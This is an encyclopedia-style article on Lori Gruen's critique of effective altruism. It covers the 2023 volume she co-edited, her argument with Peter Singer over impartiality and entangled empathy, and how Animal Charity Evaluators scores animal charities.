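# Lori Gruen's critique of effective altruism

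## Lori Gruen, effective altruism and the 2023 book

Lori Gruen is an American philosopher at Wesleyan University who works on animal ethics and feminist philosophy. She edited *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does: Critical Essays on Effective Altruism* (Oxford University Press, 2023) with the feminist writer Carol J. Adams and the philosopher Alice Crary. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that advises people on how to do good with their money and time. The book attacks it mostly for its effects on animal advocacy. Gruen makes some of her objections alone and others jointly with her co-editors. She thinks that EA favours the kinds of good it can measure, and that it settles for improving harmful systems when it ought to change them.

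### What effective altruism is

Effective altruism is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to find where money or time does the most good. Most of its followers trace it to "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", a 1972 essay by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, as Levov (2026) reports in *Getting Good*. Singer imagines someone walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. The passer-by ought to wade in, even if it means muddy clothes. Singer argues that people in rich countries have just as strong a duty to prevent deaths abroad when they can do so with little sacrifice, because distance does not weaken the duty. Two Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, found this compelling. In 2009 they launched Giving What We Can, which encourages its members to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, according to The New Republic's *What Happened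 to Effective Altruism?*, an interview with the philosopher David Edmonds. To help donors choose where to give, charity evaluators compare charities and recommend those they judge most effective. One evaluator, GiveWell, which looks for the best ways to help people alive today, was already operating when Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can.

Singer had also written *Animal Liberation* (1975), which inspired much of the modern animal movement, and he gives animal suffering the same consideration as similar human suffering. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities much as GiveWell assesses those that serve people, started in 2012. Accounts differ on how early animals came into EA. Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) counts factory farming among the movement's original concerns, while Edmonds describes a movement that began with global poverty and took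 up animals afterwards. The founding dates support Edmonds's account, though the gap is only a few years. By 2023 EA had become large and rich. Richard Pettigrew's *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023), one of the longer academic responses to Gruen's book, appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* and cited estimates of 7,400 active members and $46 billion in pledges. Crary put the amount EA groups direct each year at over $400 million. The movement has continued to hold international conferences since then, including one in New York in October 2025 that Levov attended.

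### Gruen's career and her work with Singer

Gruen first learned how people treat animals in a philosophy class, she told VINE Sanctuary, a refuge for farmed animals in Vermont, in a 2022 interview. She became vegan in the late 1970s, when so few vegan products were sold that she made her own soy milk. She completed her first degree at the University of Colorado in 1983 and then began graduate work at the University of Arizona. There she organised a protest against experiments on greyhounds at the university's medical centre, and police arrested her and four others who would not leave. She left graduate school after a year and spent about six years as an activist in Washington DC, working for animal organisations and for groups that helped homeless women with companion animals. She returned to Colorado in 1989 and finished her doctorate there in 1994. She has taught at Wesleyan since 2000,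 co-founded its animal studies programme, and has also taught philosophy to people in prison.

Gruen wrote her first book, *Animal Liberation: A Graphic Guide* (1987), with Singer during her activist years. David Hine illustrated it, and the title echoes Singer's 1975 book. Gruen and Singer also edited *Stem Cell Research: The Ethical Issues* (2007) with Laura Grabel. In 2018 Gruen edited *Critical Terms for Animal Studies*, a reference work with an entry for each of the field's main concepts. She gave the entry on activism to Singer and Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University (Sebo, *Curriculum vitae*, 2026). In *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, Crary (2020) cites that entry as a place where writers sympathetic to EA admit to "measurability bias", the tendency to favour work whose results are easy to count.

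Gruen and Singer had worked together, on and off, for more than thirty years before the book on EA appeared, so it is hard to attribute her objections to ignorance of Singer's views or to a dislike of working with people who hold them. They differ over moral theory. Singer is a utilitarian: he thinks the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Not everyone in EA agrees with him. Edmonds says that plenty of effective altruists would devote one part of their lives to doing the most good and keep the rest for other projects, and Crary notes that some advocates regard EA as independent of any moral theory. It is therefore an open question whether an objection to utilitarianism is also an objection to EA, and the force of Gruen's case depends a good deal on the answer.

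Gruen's books start from the relationships people already have with animals. *Ethics and Animals* (2011) surveys the main theories and then discusses particular problems. *Entangled Empathy* (2015), which she hoped activists would read, sets out her alternative, a form of moral attention to the needs of particular others. Gruen had worked with both of her co-editors before the 2023 book on EA, and the three shared a good deal of common ground. She wrote *Animal Crisis* (2022) with Crary and worked with Adams on the collection *Ecofeminism* (2014). One contributor to that collection, the activist pattrice jones, later wrote a chapter of the book on EA.

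### How the book came about

Crary has described how the book began. In February 2020, at an animal law and policy summit in Miami, she fell into conversation with a group that included sanctuary managers, vegan educators, directors of organisations opposed to factory farming, and some academics. The activists said that donors who followed EA principles had either deprived them of significant funding or, through the threat of doing so, pushed them towards programmes at odds with their missions. One person suggested an edited volume, and another suggested that each of them write a letter, as if to an effective altruist, explaining what was wrong. Crary had finished her letter by June, when she presented part of it in a talk for the journal *Oxford Public Philosophy*. In 2021 she published an article, *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, and she used the same title for her chapter in the book.

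According to EcoLit Books' *Book Review*, the editors' introduction describes the same conference and gives more detail on the losses. Sanctuaries had lost money because feeding and caring for rescued animals counted as an "ineffective" form of advocacy. Groups working on access to food in their own neighbourhoods had lost funds to large-scale reforms of the food industry. On the radio, in Philosophy Talk's *Summer Reading List 2023* (2023), Gruen said the editors had asked contributors to write about their experiences with effective altruists. This was before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was EA's most famous donor, collapsed. That news broke as the book was going into production.

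Much of the book is testimony, a good part of it from people whose work EA had declined to support. This testimony is valuable because nobody is better placed than the director of a sanctuary to say what happened to its budget, or what its staff gave up to please a funder. But it cannot settle whether the money did more good where it went instead, which would require a comparison with the groups that received it.

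### What the book contains

The book opens with a foreword by Amia Srinivasan, a political philosopher at Oxford. She complains that EA has treated the movements of working-class people, people of colour, women, disabled people and others as "negative examples" to correct rather than as something to learn from. Oxford Public Philosophy quotes the passage in *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism*, a set of three reviews. The editors' introduction more bluntly invites readers to see EA as "an alluring and extremely pernicious ideology". *Book critique of Effective Altruism* (2023), a post by Manuel Del Río Rodríguez on the movement's own discussion forum, highlighted that line a month before the book came out. Seventeen chapters follow the introduction, then a coda on longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

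In a review also titled *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Daniel Weltman counts eleven of the seventeen chapters as centred on animal ethics. Seven of these deal entirely with EA's approach to animal charities, and the other four base a wider criticism on EA's work on animals. The last column of the table uses this grouping.

| Chapter | Author | Subject | Focus on animals |
|---|---|---|---|
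| 1 | Brenda Sanders | Vegan outreach in Black communities | Partial |
| 2 | Simone de Lima | EA's influence in the Global South | Partial |
| 3 | Christopher Sebastian | Racism and animal advocacy | Partial |
| 4 | Andrew deCoriolis and four others | Cooperation with factory farming | Entire |
| 5 | Michael D. Wise | History of American wildlife conservation | Entire |
| 6 | Matthew C. Halteman | Black vegans, universities and religious communities | Broader |
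| 7 | David L. Clough | Christian ethics and giving to animal causes | Partial |
| 8 | pattrice jones | A wide range of objections to EA | Broader |
| 9 | Carol J. Adams | Feminist ethics of care, which starts from relationships and particular individuals | Broader |
| 10 | Elan Abrell | Cultured meat | Entire |
| 11 | Michele Simon | "Alternative proteins" | Entire |
| 12 | Krista Hiddema | The life of Esther, a rescued pig | Entire |
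| 13 | Kathy Stevens | A farmed animal sanctuary | Entire |
| 14 | Rachel McCrystal | Animals that free themselves, such as Fred the goat | Entire |
| 15 | John Sanbonmatsu | Capitalism, and the habit of treating living beings as things | Broader |
| 16 | Alice Crary | EA's moral theory and its neglect of institutions | Broader |
| 17 | Lori Gruen | Reform and revolution | Broader |

If anything, Weltman's count is low, since he places Halteman's chapter in the broader group even though its title includes "animal advocacy". Pettigrew reads the whole volume, apart from the coda, as a critique of the part of EA concerned with animals. He adds that nearly all of its objections would apply equally to the part concerned with people, if they apply to either. That seems logically right, but the evidence in the book does not extend that far. Weltman finds no discussion in it of how EA helps people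 alive today, which is the work GiveWell does and the work for which the movement first became known.

The contributors do not all agree, and they do not speak for Gruen. The three editors wrote only the introduction and the coda together, and Gruen's own chapter is the last one, "The Change We Need". Weltman observes that the chapters almost never refer to each other, and in places they conflict. For example, jones faults EA for passing over small, incremental changes for the sake of big ones, while other contributors make roughly the opposite criticism. Some contributors are also closer to the movement than others. Halteman invites effective altruists to widen their work, and he later thanked several members of the EA community for their comments on his drafts. He did so in the discussion under Lucchese's *Book Post* (2023), where an organiser of an EA group in Washington announced the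 book to fellow members and urged them to read it.

Oxford University Press advertised *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023) as "the first book-length critique of Effective Altruism". This is doubtful, because the philosopher Larry Temkin had published *Being Good in a World of Need* in 2022, which criticises EA's approach to global poverty at length and answers effective altruists directly. One could exclude Temkin's book because its subject is foreign aid and it criticises only some aspects of EA, but the same standard would exclude the 2023 book, which deals almost entirely with animal charities.

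The publisher more modestly claims, in a summary Lucchese reproduces, that this is the first edited volume to engage critically with EA. Even that may be too strong, because Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer had edited *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues* for the same press in 2019, and Weltman thinks it covers much of the same ground. The 2023 book does differ from both predecessors in who wrote it. Many of its contributors run sanctuaries, campaigns or community programmes, and they write from their experience of dealing with EA.

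Gruen has continued to make the case since the book came out, often alongside Crary. In July 2024 the two appeared on the podcast Think Like a Vegan, in an episode called *What's Effective Altruism and what are some alternatives?* The questions for discussion included how to decide whether an act meant to benefit another is effective, and whether it is effective for the beneficiary or for the person acting.

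Gruen and the defenders of EA disagree about whether moral thinking should begin with an impartial calculation of everyone's interests or with care for the particular people and animals one is already connected to. They also disagree about how to choose between animal charities, and about whether a sanctuary for a few dozen animals can be a good use of money that might slightly improve the lives of millions. Finally, they disagree about injustice and the future. Gruen and her co-editors hold that EA leaves harmful institutions in place, and that longtermism makes matters worse by drawing attention away from those suffering now.

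## Care for particular others against impartial calculation

Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and however close they are to the person deciding. Most people show considerable partiality towards relatives and friends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), and philosophers disagree about whether morality permits this. Gruen criticized Singer on this question in a 1999 paper, ten years before Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can.

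Gruen, too, cares about results. Mediamatic's *Lori Gruen*, an undated profile on the website of an Amsterdam arts centre, lists two commitments that guide most of her work. One is to the view that ethics should aim mainly at enhancing well-being, and the other is to justice, especially where philosophers have overlooked an unfair distribution of benefits and burdens. The profile also describes her as an unusual kind of consequentialist, someone who judges acts by their consequences. Gruen probably wrote this description herself, since it switches from "she" to "my consequentialism" mid-sentence. Singer is a consequentialist too, so their disagreement is over where moral thinking should start.

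### The argument with Singer

Gruen's paper, "Must Utilitarians Be Impartial?", is the seventh chapter of *Singer and His Critics*, edited by the philosopher Dale Jamieson. An unsigned blog essay, *Peter Singer and Preference Utilitarianism* (2015), goes through the paper with page references. This second-hand account mixes Gruen's points with new ones, but the main steps of her argument are clear enough.

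Gruen considers a defence of partiality that goes back to William Godwin, the eighteenth-century English radical. If people do more good overall by giving some priority to those close to them, a utilitarian has good reason to let them. Singer took a more developed version from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, who separated two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow general rules because they have no time to work out the consequences of everything they do. At the critical level, they reason about unusual cases and, presumably, about which rules to adopt. The blog essay gives the example of a mother deciding whether to provide for her own child first. If she thinks critically about that one decision, every child's interests count equally. But if children generally do better when parents look after their own, critical thinking supports a rule of doing so, and she is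 right to follow it. Hare believed that they do, and Baertschi (2016), in *L’impartialité et le point de vue moral*, quotes his remark that children would probably fare worse if mothers cared equally about every child in the world.

Gruen relays the objection that this defence gives relationships no value of their own. It allows a parent to favour a child only as far as doing so produces the best outcome for everyone, so the love between them matters morally only as a means. She also questions a shorter argument of Singer's, that a rule that parents should buy treats for their own children first is impartial in the sense that it applies to all parents alike. Gruen replies that this is only formal impartiality, meaning that the rule singles out no particular person. Singer's own principle requires substantive impartiality, meaning that the person deciding must weigh everyone's interests equally.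 A rule can be formally impartial and still require every parent to give their own child's interests more weight.

The point about treats seems right, but it does not answer Hare's defence, in which substantive impartiality comes in at the critical level, when someone chooses the rule. The complaint about means is harder to answer. A utilitarian can say that the theory explains what makes acts right and does not prescribe motives, so a mother may love her child for the child's own sake. Baertschi grants that Singer's utilitarianism is not strictly a theory of motives, but he presses a case in which the general benefits of parental love do not apply. A father can save either his own child from a fire or his neighbour's five children. He is best placed to save the five, so the usual reason for leaving children to their own parents does not hold, and the impartial answer is to leave his own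 child behind. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Bernard Williams, Baertschi adds that a father who saved his son out of general benevolence, and not simply because it was his son, would have had one thought too many.

Singer accepts some of this. In *Practical Ethics*, as Baertschi quotes it, he says that ethics lets people keep personal relationships and partial affections but requires them to assess the claims of those their actions affect with some independence from their feelings for those people. He allows a slight preference for those close to us, because a recognised system of responsibilities has advantages. According to *The Loving Tensions of Peter Singer* (2014), a blog post about a conversation between Singer and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, he also acknowledges that relationships get their meaning from treating some people differently from others. Kuhse, Singer and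 Rickard (1998) titled an article *Reconciling impartial morality and a feminist ethic of care*. But Singer has not given up the basic claim. In *Outsiders* (2004), he identified the most disputed part of his view as the suggestion that we owe a stranger as much help as we owe a neighbour's child.

He also gives a good counterexample to any morality based on affection. Some people feel closer to their cat than to their neighbour, but hardly anyone thinks they should rescue the cat from a fire first. The example is weaker against the theory Gruen later developed, which requires attention more than affection.

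### Entangled empathy

Gruen explained the theory of *Entangled Empathy* (2015) more technically in a reply to critics, *Expressing Entangled Empathy* (2017). Federica Basaglia translated the reply into Italian, with a long introduction, as *Esprimere il coinvolgimento empatico* (2017). The theory belongs to care ethics, the feminist approach that Adams helped to develop. Gruen thinks traditional theories, including Singer's, are alienating because they turn the person deciding into a calculator and treat those who suffer as nameless and interchangeable. She draws part of this criticism from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who compared the moral agent of such theories to a shopper who walks in, looks over the goods and picks one. Gruen wants a theory that also covers what happens between choices, while people are learning to see their situation properly.

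Gruen calls entangled empathy "a type of caring perception" (quoted by the Center for Building a Culture of Empathy), through which a person perceives how well life is going for another being, as that being experiences it. The process involves both feeling and thought, and it begins when someone recognises a relationship. *Gruen Discusses Her New Book Entangled Empathy* (Rubenstein, 2015) quotes her as saying that we are already in relationships with all sorts of animals, human and non-human, and that most of these are "not very good ones". Her examples extend far beyond friends and pets to the enslaved children who pick cocoa beans, the workers in clothing sweatshops, and the orangutans whom the demand for palm oil is driving towards extinction. A person who buys chocolate has a relationship with those children even if she has never thought about them.

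She then tries to take up the other's perspective, which requires information as well as imagination. When the other is an animal, Gruen would ask how people raised her, what members of her species normally do and whether she has the chance to do it, which companions matter to her, and whether she can be alone when she wants to be.

The empathiser also has to check that she is not projecting her own state of mind onto the other. She keeps her own values and looks at the situation from the outside as well as from within. She may still overestimate or underestimate what the other feels, but knowing more about the particular case can correct this. She may also withhold her attention from some individuals altogether, or give so much of it that she neglects herself, and Gruen regards these mistakes as harder to correct. In a lecture reported by The Quinnipiac Chronicle, she warned of a "sameness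 bias" towards those who resemble us. Finally, the empathiser acts to protect or promote the other's well-being. Gruen says this takes practice, and she expects people to make mistakes and learn from them.

For Gruen, sympathy is a response to something bad that has happened to someone else. The sympathiser feels concern from the outside and need not share or investigate the other's experience. Entangled empathy applies to good experiences as well as bad ones, and requires understanding how the other came to be in that situation. Gruen also distinguishes it from catching another's mood and from imagining oneself in another's place. The Chronicle's reporter nonetheless explained it as putting yourself in someone else's shoes, which suggests the distinction is easy to miss.

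Entangled empathy differs from impartial concern mainly in the reason it gives for caring. For a utilitarian, others matter because they can be happy or suffer, and any two who suffer equally have an equal claim. Gruen holds that we should attend to others because our relationships with them partly make us who we are, including our ability to act. Much of the process would still be useful to an impartial donor, who needs to know what hens need in order to improve a hen's life.

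### The critics of entangled empathy

In 2017 the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* published a symposium on the book, with three commentaries and Gruen's reply. Two of the commentators asked about a torturer. A skilled sadist must know exactly what his victim feels, so he seems to have plenty of empathy. Cherry (2017), in *What an [En]tangled Web We Weave*, takes the example from Martha Nussbaum and argues that recognising a relationship would not be enough to exclude him. She thinks that excluding him requires sympathy, compassion or some other moral emotion. Meyers (2017), in *Commentary on Entangled Empathy by Lori Gruen*, thinks Gruen needs an objective account of well-being. Without one, two people from the same violent culture could empathise with each other and become more convinced that violence is good.

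Gruen answers that the torturer is only good at reading behaviour. Entangled empathy also requires attention to the values behind what he does, and it aims at the victim's well-being. This excludes the torturer, but by definition. The aim makes entangled empathy moral, and empathy serves that aim by supplying understanding. Gruen also says she deliberately leaves the idea of well-being open, so Meyers's two violent friends remain a problem.

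Cherry also doubts that reflecting on a relationship will move anyone to act. She imagines a woman and her friends, tired after walking around Central Park, who refuse a carriage ride because the horses look thirsty and overworked. They give the horse water and try to persuade the driver to consider the horse's perspective. Cherry thinks they act because they already care about horses for their own sake, and that other visitors could notice the same relationship and walk on. Gruen largely accepts this limit. She says that her theory is for people who already want to act well, and that no answer to the question "why be ethical?" has fully convinced her. She offers those people a motive by arguing that if others partly make us who we are, there is no sharp line between acting for ourselves and acting for them. Meyers finds this unconvincing because Gruen seems to derive a claim about how people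 ought to behave from one about what a self is.

Debes (2017), in *Understanding Others in an Alienating World*, is more sympathetic but worries that Gruen sets an implausible standard for successful empathy. We interpret animals through human concepts, and the animals cannot confirm or correct our interpretations. Gruen grants much of this. She accepts that white people in a racist society cannot understand the weight of racism, and asks what hope there is, then, of understanding a dairy cow or a laboratory rat. She answers that patient attention usually yields only a glimpse, but that a glimpse is still worth having. Debes also finds her picture of "traditional" moral theory too sweeping. Basaglia agrees, and mentions Hume, Mill and Kant as philosophers it does not fit. The same question arises when Gruen and her co-editors discuss EA, because they attribute to the whole movement a strict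 impartiality that many of its members may not hold.

### The case against effective altruism

In their introduction to the 2023 book, Gruen, Adams and Crary say that impartiality, one of EA's central commitments, conflicts with an ethics of care. In their example, EA funders will support an animal sanctuary's care for its animals if this leads to further good elsewhere, such as visitors giving to other animal charities. The editors object that such funders do not value care and empathy at all, and reduce them to "mere means to other ends". They add that this makes important parts of the carers' lives invisible.

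This objection applies the one in Gruen's 1999 paper to the sanctuary worker instead of the parent. It partly captures how it feels to explain one's work to such a funder. But a donor can ask what else a sanctuary achieves without telling its staff to love the animals for the sake of the publicity, or regarding the care as worthless in itself. An impartial donor counts the direct benefit to the animals, but that benefit is small compared with what the same money might do for a much larger number.

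Crary goes further than her co-editors. She is willing to leave aside whether EA depends on consequentialism, because she thinks the whole idea of doing the "most good" is confused. In her chapter of the book, she attacks what she calls an "Archimedean" view, in which someone tries to judge what matters from outside every particular moral outlook. The name comes from Archimedes, who said he could move the earth if he had somewhere to stand. Crary argues that nobody can judge values from outside in this way. She holds that values are part of the world, but that only a person with a developed moral sensibility can perceive them. Someone who sets that sensibility aside can no longer tell what matters, and tends to read the moral position they already favour into the supposedly neutral view.

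If Crary is right, effective altruists cannot fix their method by adding care to the list of things they count, because they have set aside the ability to recognise what belongs on the list. However, impartiality does not obviously require the detachment she describes. A donor could use all her moral sensibility to understand what confinement does to a pig, then give one pig's suffering the same weight as another's. Crary also needs a way to tell whose sensibility is accurate, because people who are confident in their moral perceptions often disagree.

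### Weighing Singer's mother against fifty children

Pettigrew's *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* denies that impariality is a central commitment of EA. Effective altruists ask rich people to give away part of their income, and to give it to, say, a charity that distributes malaria nets before their local community centre. He argues that neither request depends on counting everyone equally. A donor who gives her neighbours' well-being ten times the weight of a stranger's should still help the stranger whenever her money would do the stranger more than ten times as much good. The gap between rich and poor countries is so wide that it often would.

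Pettigrew also thinks the contributors misjudge what motivates effective altruists. In his experience, they care no less than other people about those they love, and more about people they have never met. Adams accuses Singer of taking the view from nowhere, and Pettigrew suggests that many effective altruists are trying to take "the view from everywhere". This is a fair answer to the claim that EA is cold. But it is one reviewer's impression of the people he has met, and it does not show that the calculation itself leaves nothing out.

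Adams's main example is Singer's decision to pay for the care of his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease. When an interviewer asked in 1999 how this fitted with his views, Singer answered that it was "probably not the best use you could make of my money". Adams, writing for herself in chapter 9, thinks he was right to pay but should not have disowned his reason for doing so. In her view, he could have said that he cared about his mother and had a responsibility to help her.

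Pettigrew, who watched his own grandmother suffer in a nursing home for ten years, does not treat the choice lightly. He does not know what Singer spent, so he uses the average cost of a place in a British care home, about £800 a week. Over five years that is £208,000, which he rounds to £200,000. He says effective altruists estimate that the same sum would prevent the deaths of fifty children, or one for every £4,000. Singer could give his mother's comfort far more weight than a stranger's and still find it hard to justify choosing it over fifty lives. If five years of good care were worth as much to her as survival is to one child, he would have to give her interests more than fifty times the weight of a child's. The conclusion does not depend much on the exact cost, since the money would still save five children if preventing a death cost £40,000.

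A defender of Adams could reply that a responsibility to one's mother is not the kind of thing that can be weighed against other people's interests, but very few people would hold to this however many people were affected. Pettigrew points out that most of us would accept killing one person to save a billion, and anyone who accepts that trade-off has to say why fifty is too few. Adams may well have an answer, but it would have to explain where the limit lies, and not only that care matters.

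Pettigrew himself says that his argument is less comfortable for utilitarians than it may look. Williams objected that a utilitarian cannot have integrity. On the reading Pettigrew follows, this means that she can never commit herself to anything except utilitarianism, because she must be ready to drop any other commitment, even one to look after her mother, whenever dropping it would do more good. This might not matter if such choices were rare. Pettigrew says that his relationship with his family would not suffer from knowing that they would save fifty lives before helping him, as long as they almost never had to choose. But effective altruists have shown that rich people face this choice all the time, since there is nearly always a cheap way to save a stranger's life. The better they get at finding charities that do this, the more often a utilitarian has a reason to abandon the people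 who rely on her. Giving some people's interests more weight than others' reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a large enough benefit elsewhere will outweigh any finite extra weight.

Pettigrew then argues that the same facts count against care ethics. Caring mainly for one's own circle would do little harm in a world without much inequality. In our world, the people close to a rich person are mostly rich too, so if they look after one another, the money stays among the rich.

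This counter-charge seems stronger against Adams's defence of Singer's spending than against Gruen. Gruen has said that entangled empathy is not only for those closest to us, and she and the philosopher Chris Cuomo have argued that people learn to imagine the lives of distant others in their close relationships. Her rich donor has obligations to the child who picked the cocoa as well as to her own mother. But once relationships extend that far, almost everyone has some claim on the donor, and she has to choose between them just as an effective altruist does. Gruen tells her to attend carefully to each, but does not offer a rule for deciding whom to help when she cannot afford to help them all. Gruen might say that no such rule exists and that the demand for one is part of what is wrong with traditional moral theory, but the donor would still have to decide where to send the money.

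## How effective altruists choose animal charities

Many donors who want to help animals let Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) choose the charities. According to *Meet the candidates donation election 2025*, a post on the EA movement's forum, ACE influenced $12.3 million of donations in its 2024–25 financial year and estimates that $6.4 million of this would not otherwise have reached its recommended charities. ACE recommends only a few charities at a time so that scarce money goes to the groups it is most confident about. Several contributors to the 2023 book think this approach deprives good work of funds.

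### How Animal Charity Evaluators makes its choice

ACE opens applications every spring and also invites charities that look promising. To pass the initial eligibility screening, a charity must work mainly for farmed or wild animals, which are by far the most numerous, and have enough income to suggest that it could use the extra donations a recommendation brings. Mak (2026), in *Announcing the Charities Under Evaluation in 2026*, reports that 28 charities passed this screening in 2026. ACE's staff then studied how each one expected to help animals, made rough estimates of cost-effectiveness, and chose six for a full evaluation. Four of the six had two-year recommendations that were about to expire. In the previous round, ACE evaluated nine of 24 eligible applicants and recommended five, according to Animal Charity Evaluators' *Apply for Charity Evaluations*.

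Animal Charity Evaluators' *How We Evaluate Charities* describes a scoring model that the staff also use to narrow the field. It has five factors: how many animals of the relevant kind live in the country, how much suffering or enjoyment each can experience, how likely that type of work is to succeed there, how little money animal groups there already receive, and how much influence the country has on others. A group campaigning for farmed fish in a large country with few other animal charities would do well on most of these factors. The staff discuss the results and vote.

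The full evaluation has three criteria, and Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) sets out the 2025 version in *Evaluation Criteria*. The most important criterion is impact, which ACE assesses in two ways. First, it writes down a "theory of change", the steps by which the charity's activities should help animals. Staff look for evidence at each step, rate the whole chain on a five-point scale from "not convinced" to "fully convinced", and note how unsure they are of the rating. Second, they divide the benefit to animals by the cost for some of the charity's programmes.

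ACE measures the benefit in Suffering-Adjusted Days, a unit it adapted from the charity incubator Ambitious Impact. One unit is roughly a day of intense pain for one animal, adjusted for how bad the suffering is, how likely the species is to be conscious, and how much pain and pleasure its members can feel. ACE also estimates what would have happened without the charity and how much credit belongs to other groups.

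Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign gets a million hens out of cages and spares each of them 10 days of intense pain. Suppose also that half the hens would have left their cages anyway, and that the charity deserves 40% of the credit for the rest. The campaign has then averted 1,000,000 × 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 million days of pain, or 10 days per dollar if it cost $200,000. A sanctuary that spent the same money on 100 hens would have to avert 20,000 days per hen to match it, which is more than fifty years. Even if the charity deserved only 4% of the credit, the sanctuary would have to avert over five years of intense pain per hen. So a sanctuary can compete only if it does a great deal of good beyond its own animals, for example by changing visitors' minds, and that good is hard to measure.

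ACE is open about how rough these estimates are. It labels its inputs by how uncertain they are and often gives an optimistic, a conservative and a best guess. When a plausible range spans several orders of magnitude, it stops estimating suffering and counts something simpler, such as animals spared or people reached. It admits that these counts are much less useful for comparing charities.

The other two criteria are room for more funding and organisational health. ACE asks how much more a charity could spend well over the next two years, and assumes that a recommended charity must be able to use at least $200,000 a year in extra donations. It also surveys the charity's staff, requires at least 65% of them to answer, and provides an anonymous form for reporting harassment. These checks are relevant to Adams's complaint in the book about harm done by sexual harassers in the EA community.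 ACE considers the treatment of staff in its evaluations, but says it lacks the time and expertise to investigate harassment reports fully.

### Measurability bias and lost funding

ACE provides some of the best evidence of measurability bias. In describing its criteria, it says that many programmes are "not a natural fit" for cost-effectiveness analysis because they aim at complex, long-term changes such as a shift in public attitudes. ACE often has to restrict the analysis to outcomes it can measure more easily. In 2026 it decided not to re-evaluate the Good Food Fund, which it recommended at the time. Mak says this was partly because ACE now wants more measurable results from charities that work in unpredictable environments. The difficulty extends beyond grassroots groups. Faunalytics, which does research for animal advocates, titled its account of a recent ACE review *The Quiet Power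 Of Research*, with a subtitle about the challenge of evaluating what research achieves.

This does not show which charities would do better under a fairer method. Nobody knows how large the unmeasured effects are, and they could be harmful as well as good. A cage-free campaign may also change public attitudes in ways that ACE leaves out. The theory-of-change analysis gives a charity some chance to argue for effects it cannot quantify, but a charity that relies on such effects has to persuade ACE's staff with reasoning alone, while its competitors also have figures.

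Crary calls the EA rating groups "king-makers" and says that they partly defund the organisations they judge ineffective. The size of this loss is hard to judge, because ACE's figures for the money it influences do not show how much would otherwise have gone to sanctuaries or community groups. A small group, such as a few volunteers who teach vegan cooking in one neighbourhood, would probably fail the income test and could hardly spend another $200,000 a year, however good its work was. ACE also runs Movement Grants, a separate programme through which groups can apply for money. In 2024 Giving What We Can, itself an EA organisation, declined to rely on ACE's charity recommendations but accepted Movement Grants as a good use of money, as ACE acknowledged in its response to *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*.

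In the book's last chapter, Gruen herself complains that EA's priorities "marginalize some of the most committed activists and their work". She may mean that committed people deserve support because of their commitment, in which case an effective altruist will reply that the money is for the animals. Or she may mean that a movement loses something when its most committed people run out of money. That is a claim about results, so ACE should care about it. Such people may recruit others and keep going for decades, but it would be very difficult to measure what they achieve, which is the sort of problem the editors have in mind.

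Other contributors say that the people making these decisions don't know enough about the places where the work happens. In chapter 1, Brenda Sanders argues that only someone who knows how activism works in Black communities can judge whether hers is effective. She calls the failure to fund a Black activist's work in those communities "racist, plain and simple". ACE consults experts who know a charity's circumstances, but says that gaps in its staff's knowledge limit its judgements. Most of its staff live in the United States and western Europe. Sanders wants local activists to have the authority to say what works, rather than only being consulted.

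### Cage-free eggs, meat substitutes and Esther the pig

Chapter 4, "Animal Advocacy's Stockholm Syndrome", contains the book's most persuasive example. Andrew deCoriolis and his four co-authors discuss campaigns in India, where factory farms have not yet taken over all egg production and some eggs still come from hens that roam freely all their lives. They argue that a cage-free egg from a factory farm is only slightly better than a standard one, and far worse than an egg from a free-roaming hen. But a conscientious middle-class shopper in an Indian city cannot tell this, because the animal groups she trusts recommend the cage-free egg, so she may buy from a factory farm while trying to be kind to hens.

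The case for cage-free campaigns comes largely from places where most hens were already in cages. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the main funder of animal work in EA, called such campaigns "extremely cost-effective". One of its arguments compared what companies did when campaigners were focused on hens with what they did when campaigners were not. Burger King pledged to go cage-free in April 2012, but McDonald's made a pledge about crates for pregnant pigs the next month, and campaigners turned their attention to pigs. No other major food company promised to go cage-free in the following two years. Campaigners returned to hens in late 2014, and many large companies then made pledges. This suggests that companies were responding to pressure and would not have acted on their own. However, this is only one episode, and other things may have changed between 2012 and 2014. Companies also have to carry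 out their pledges before any hens leave their cages.

A more recent assessment by Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), *Better for Animals*, is favourable but more cautious. It rates corporate campaigns for better welfare as "very promising" because there is relatively plentiful evidence that they work, at least in the shorter term. ACE expects the results to vary a lot with context. Campaigns probably do better where a few large retailers dominate the market and compete on reputation, where the public already cares about animals, and where the demand is simple enough for an auditor to check.

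These findings are compatible with the chapter on India. A campaign can help hens in a country where nearly all of them live in cages and harm hens in a country where many do not. ACE's scoring model estimates how likely a campaign is to succeed in a given country, but the concern about India is that a successful campaign could harm hens. That concern belongs in ACE's theory-of-change analysis, which covers how charities handle the risks of their work. Settling it would require finding out which eggs Indian shoppers were buying before they switched to cage-free ones.

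The second case concerns meat substitutes, which EA funders have supported as a way to replace factory farming. Simone de Lima writes about Brazil in chapter 2, and Sanders writes about low-income communities of colour in the United States. According to Pettigrew's *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, both say that selling plant-based "fake meat" in supermarkets or fast-food chains will probably not change what these people eat, because it costs too much and they live far from the shops that sell it. De Lima also asks why advocates should celebrate when agribusiness and fast-food firms add a vegan product to their range while lobbying against environmental and animal protection laws.

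The point about price and distance is a good one that an outsider could easily miss. But it shows that substitutes will do little for certain groups at present, not that the money would do more good elsewhere. A funder might expect prices to fall, or might be aiming at richer city-dwellers who eat more meat. De Lima's objection to the companies is different, because it would still apply if the products were cheap and everybody bought them. An effective altruist would want to know how much, if at all, the partnership helps the firms block reform.

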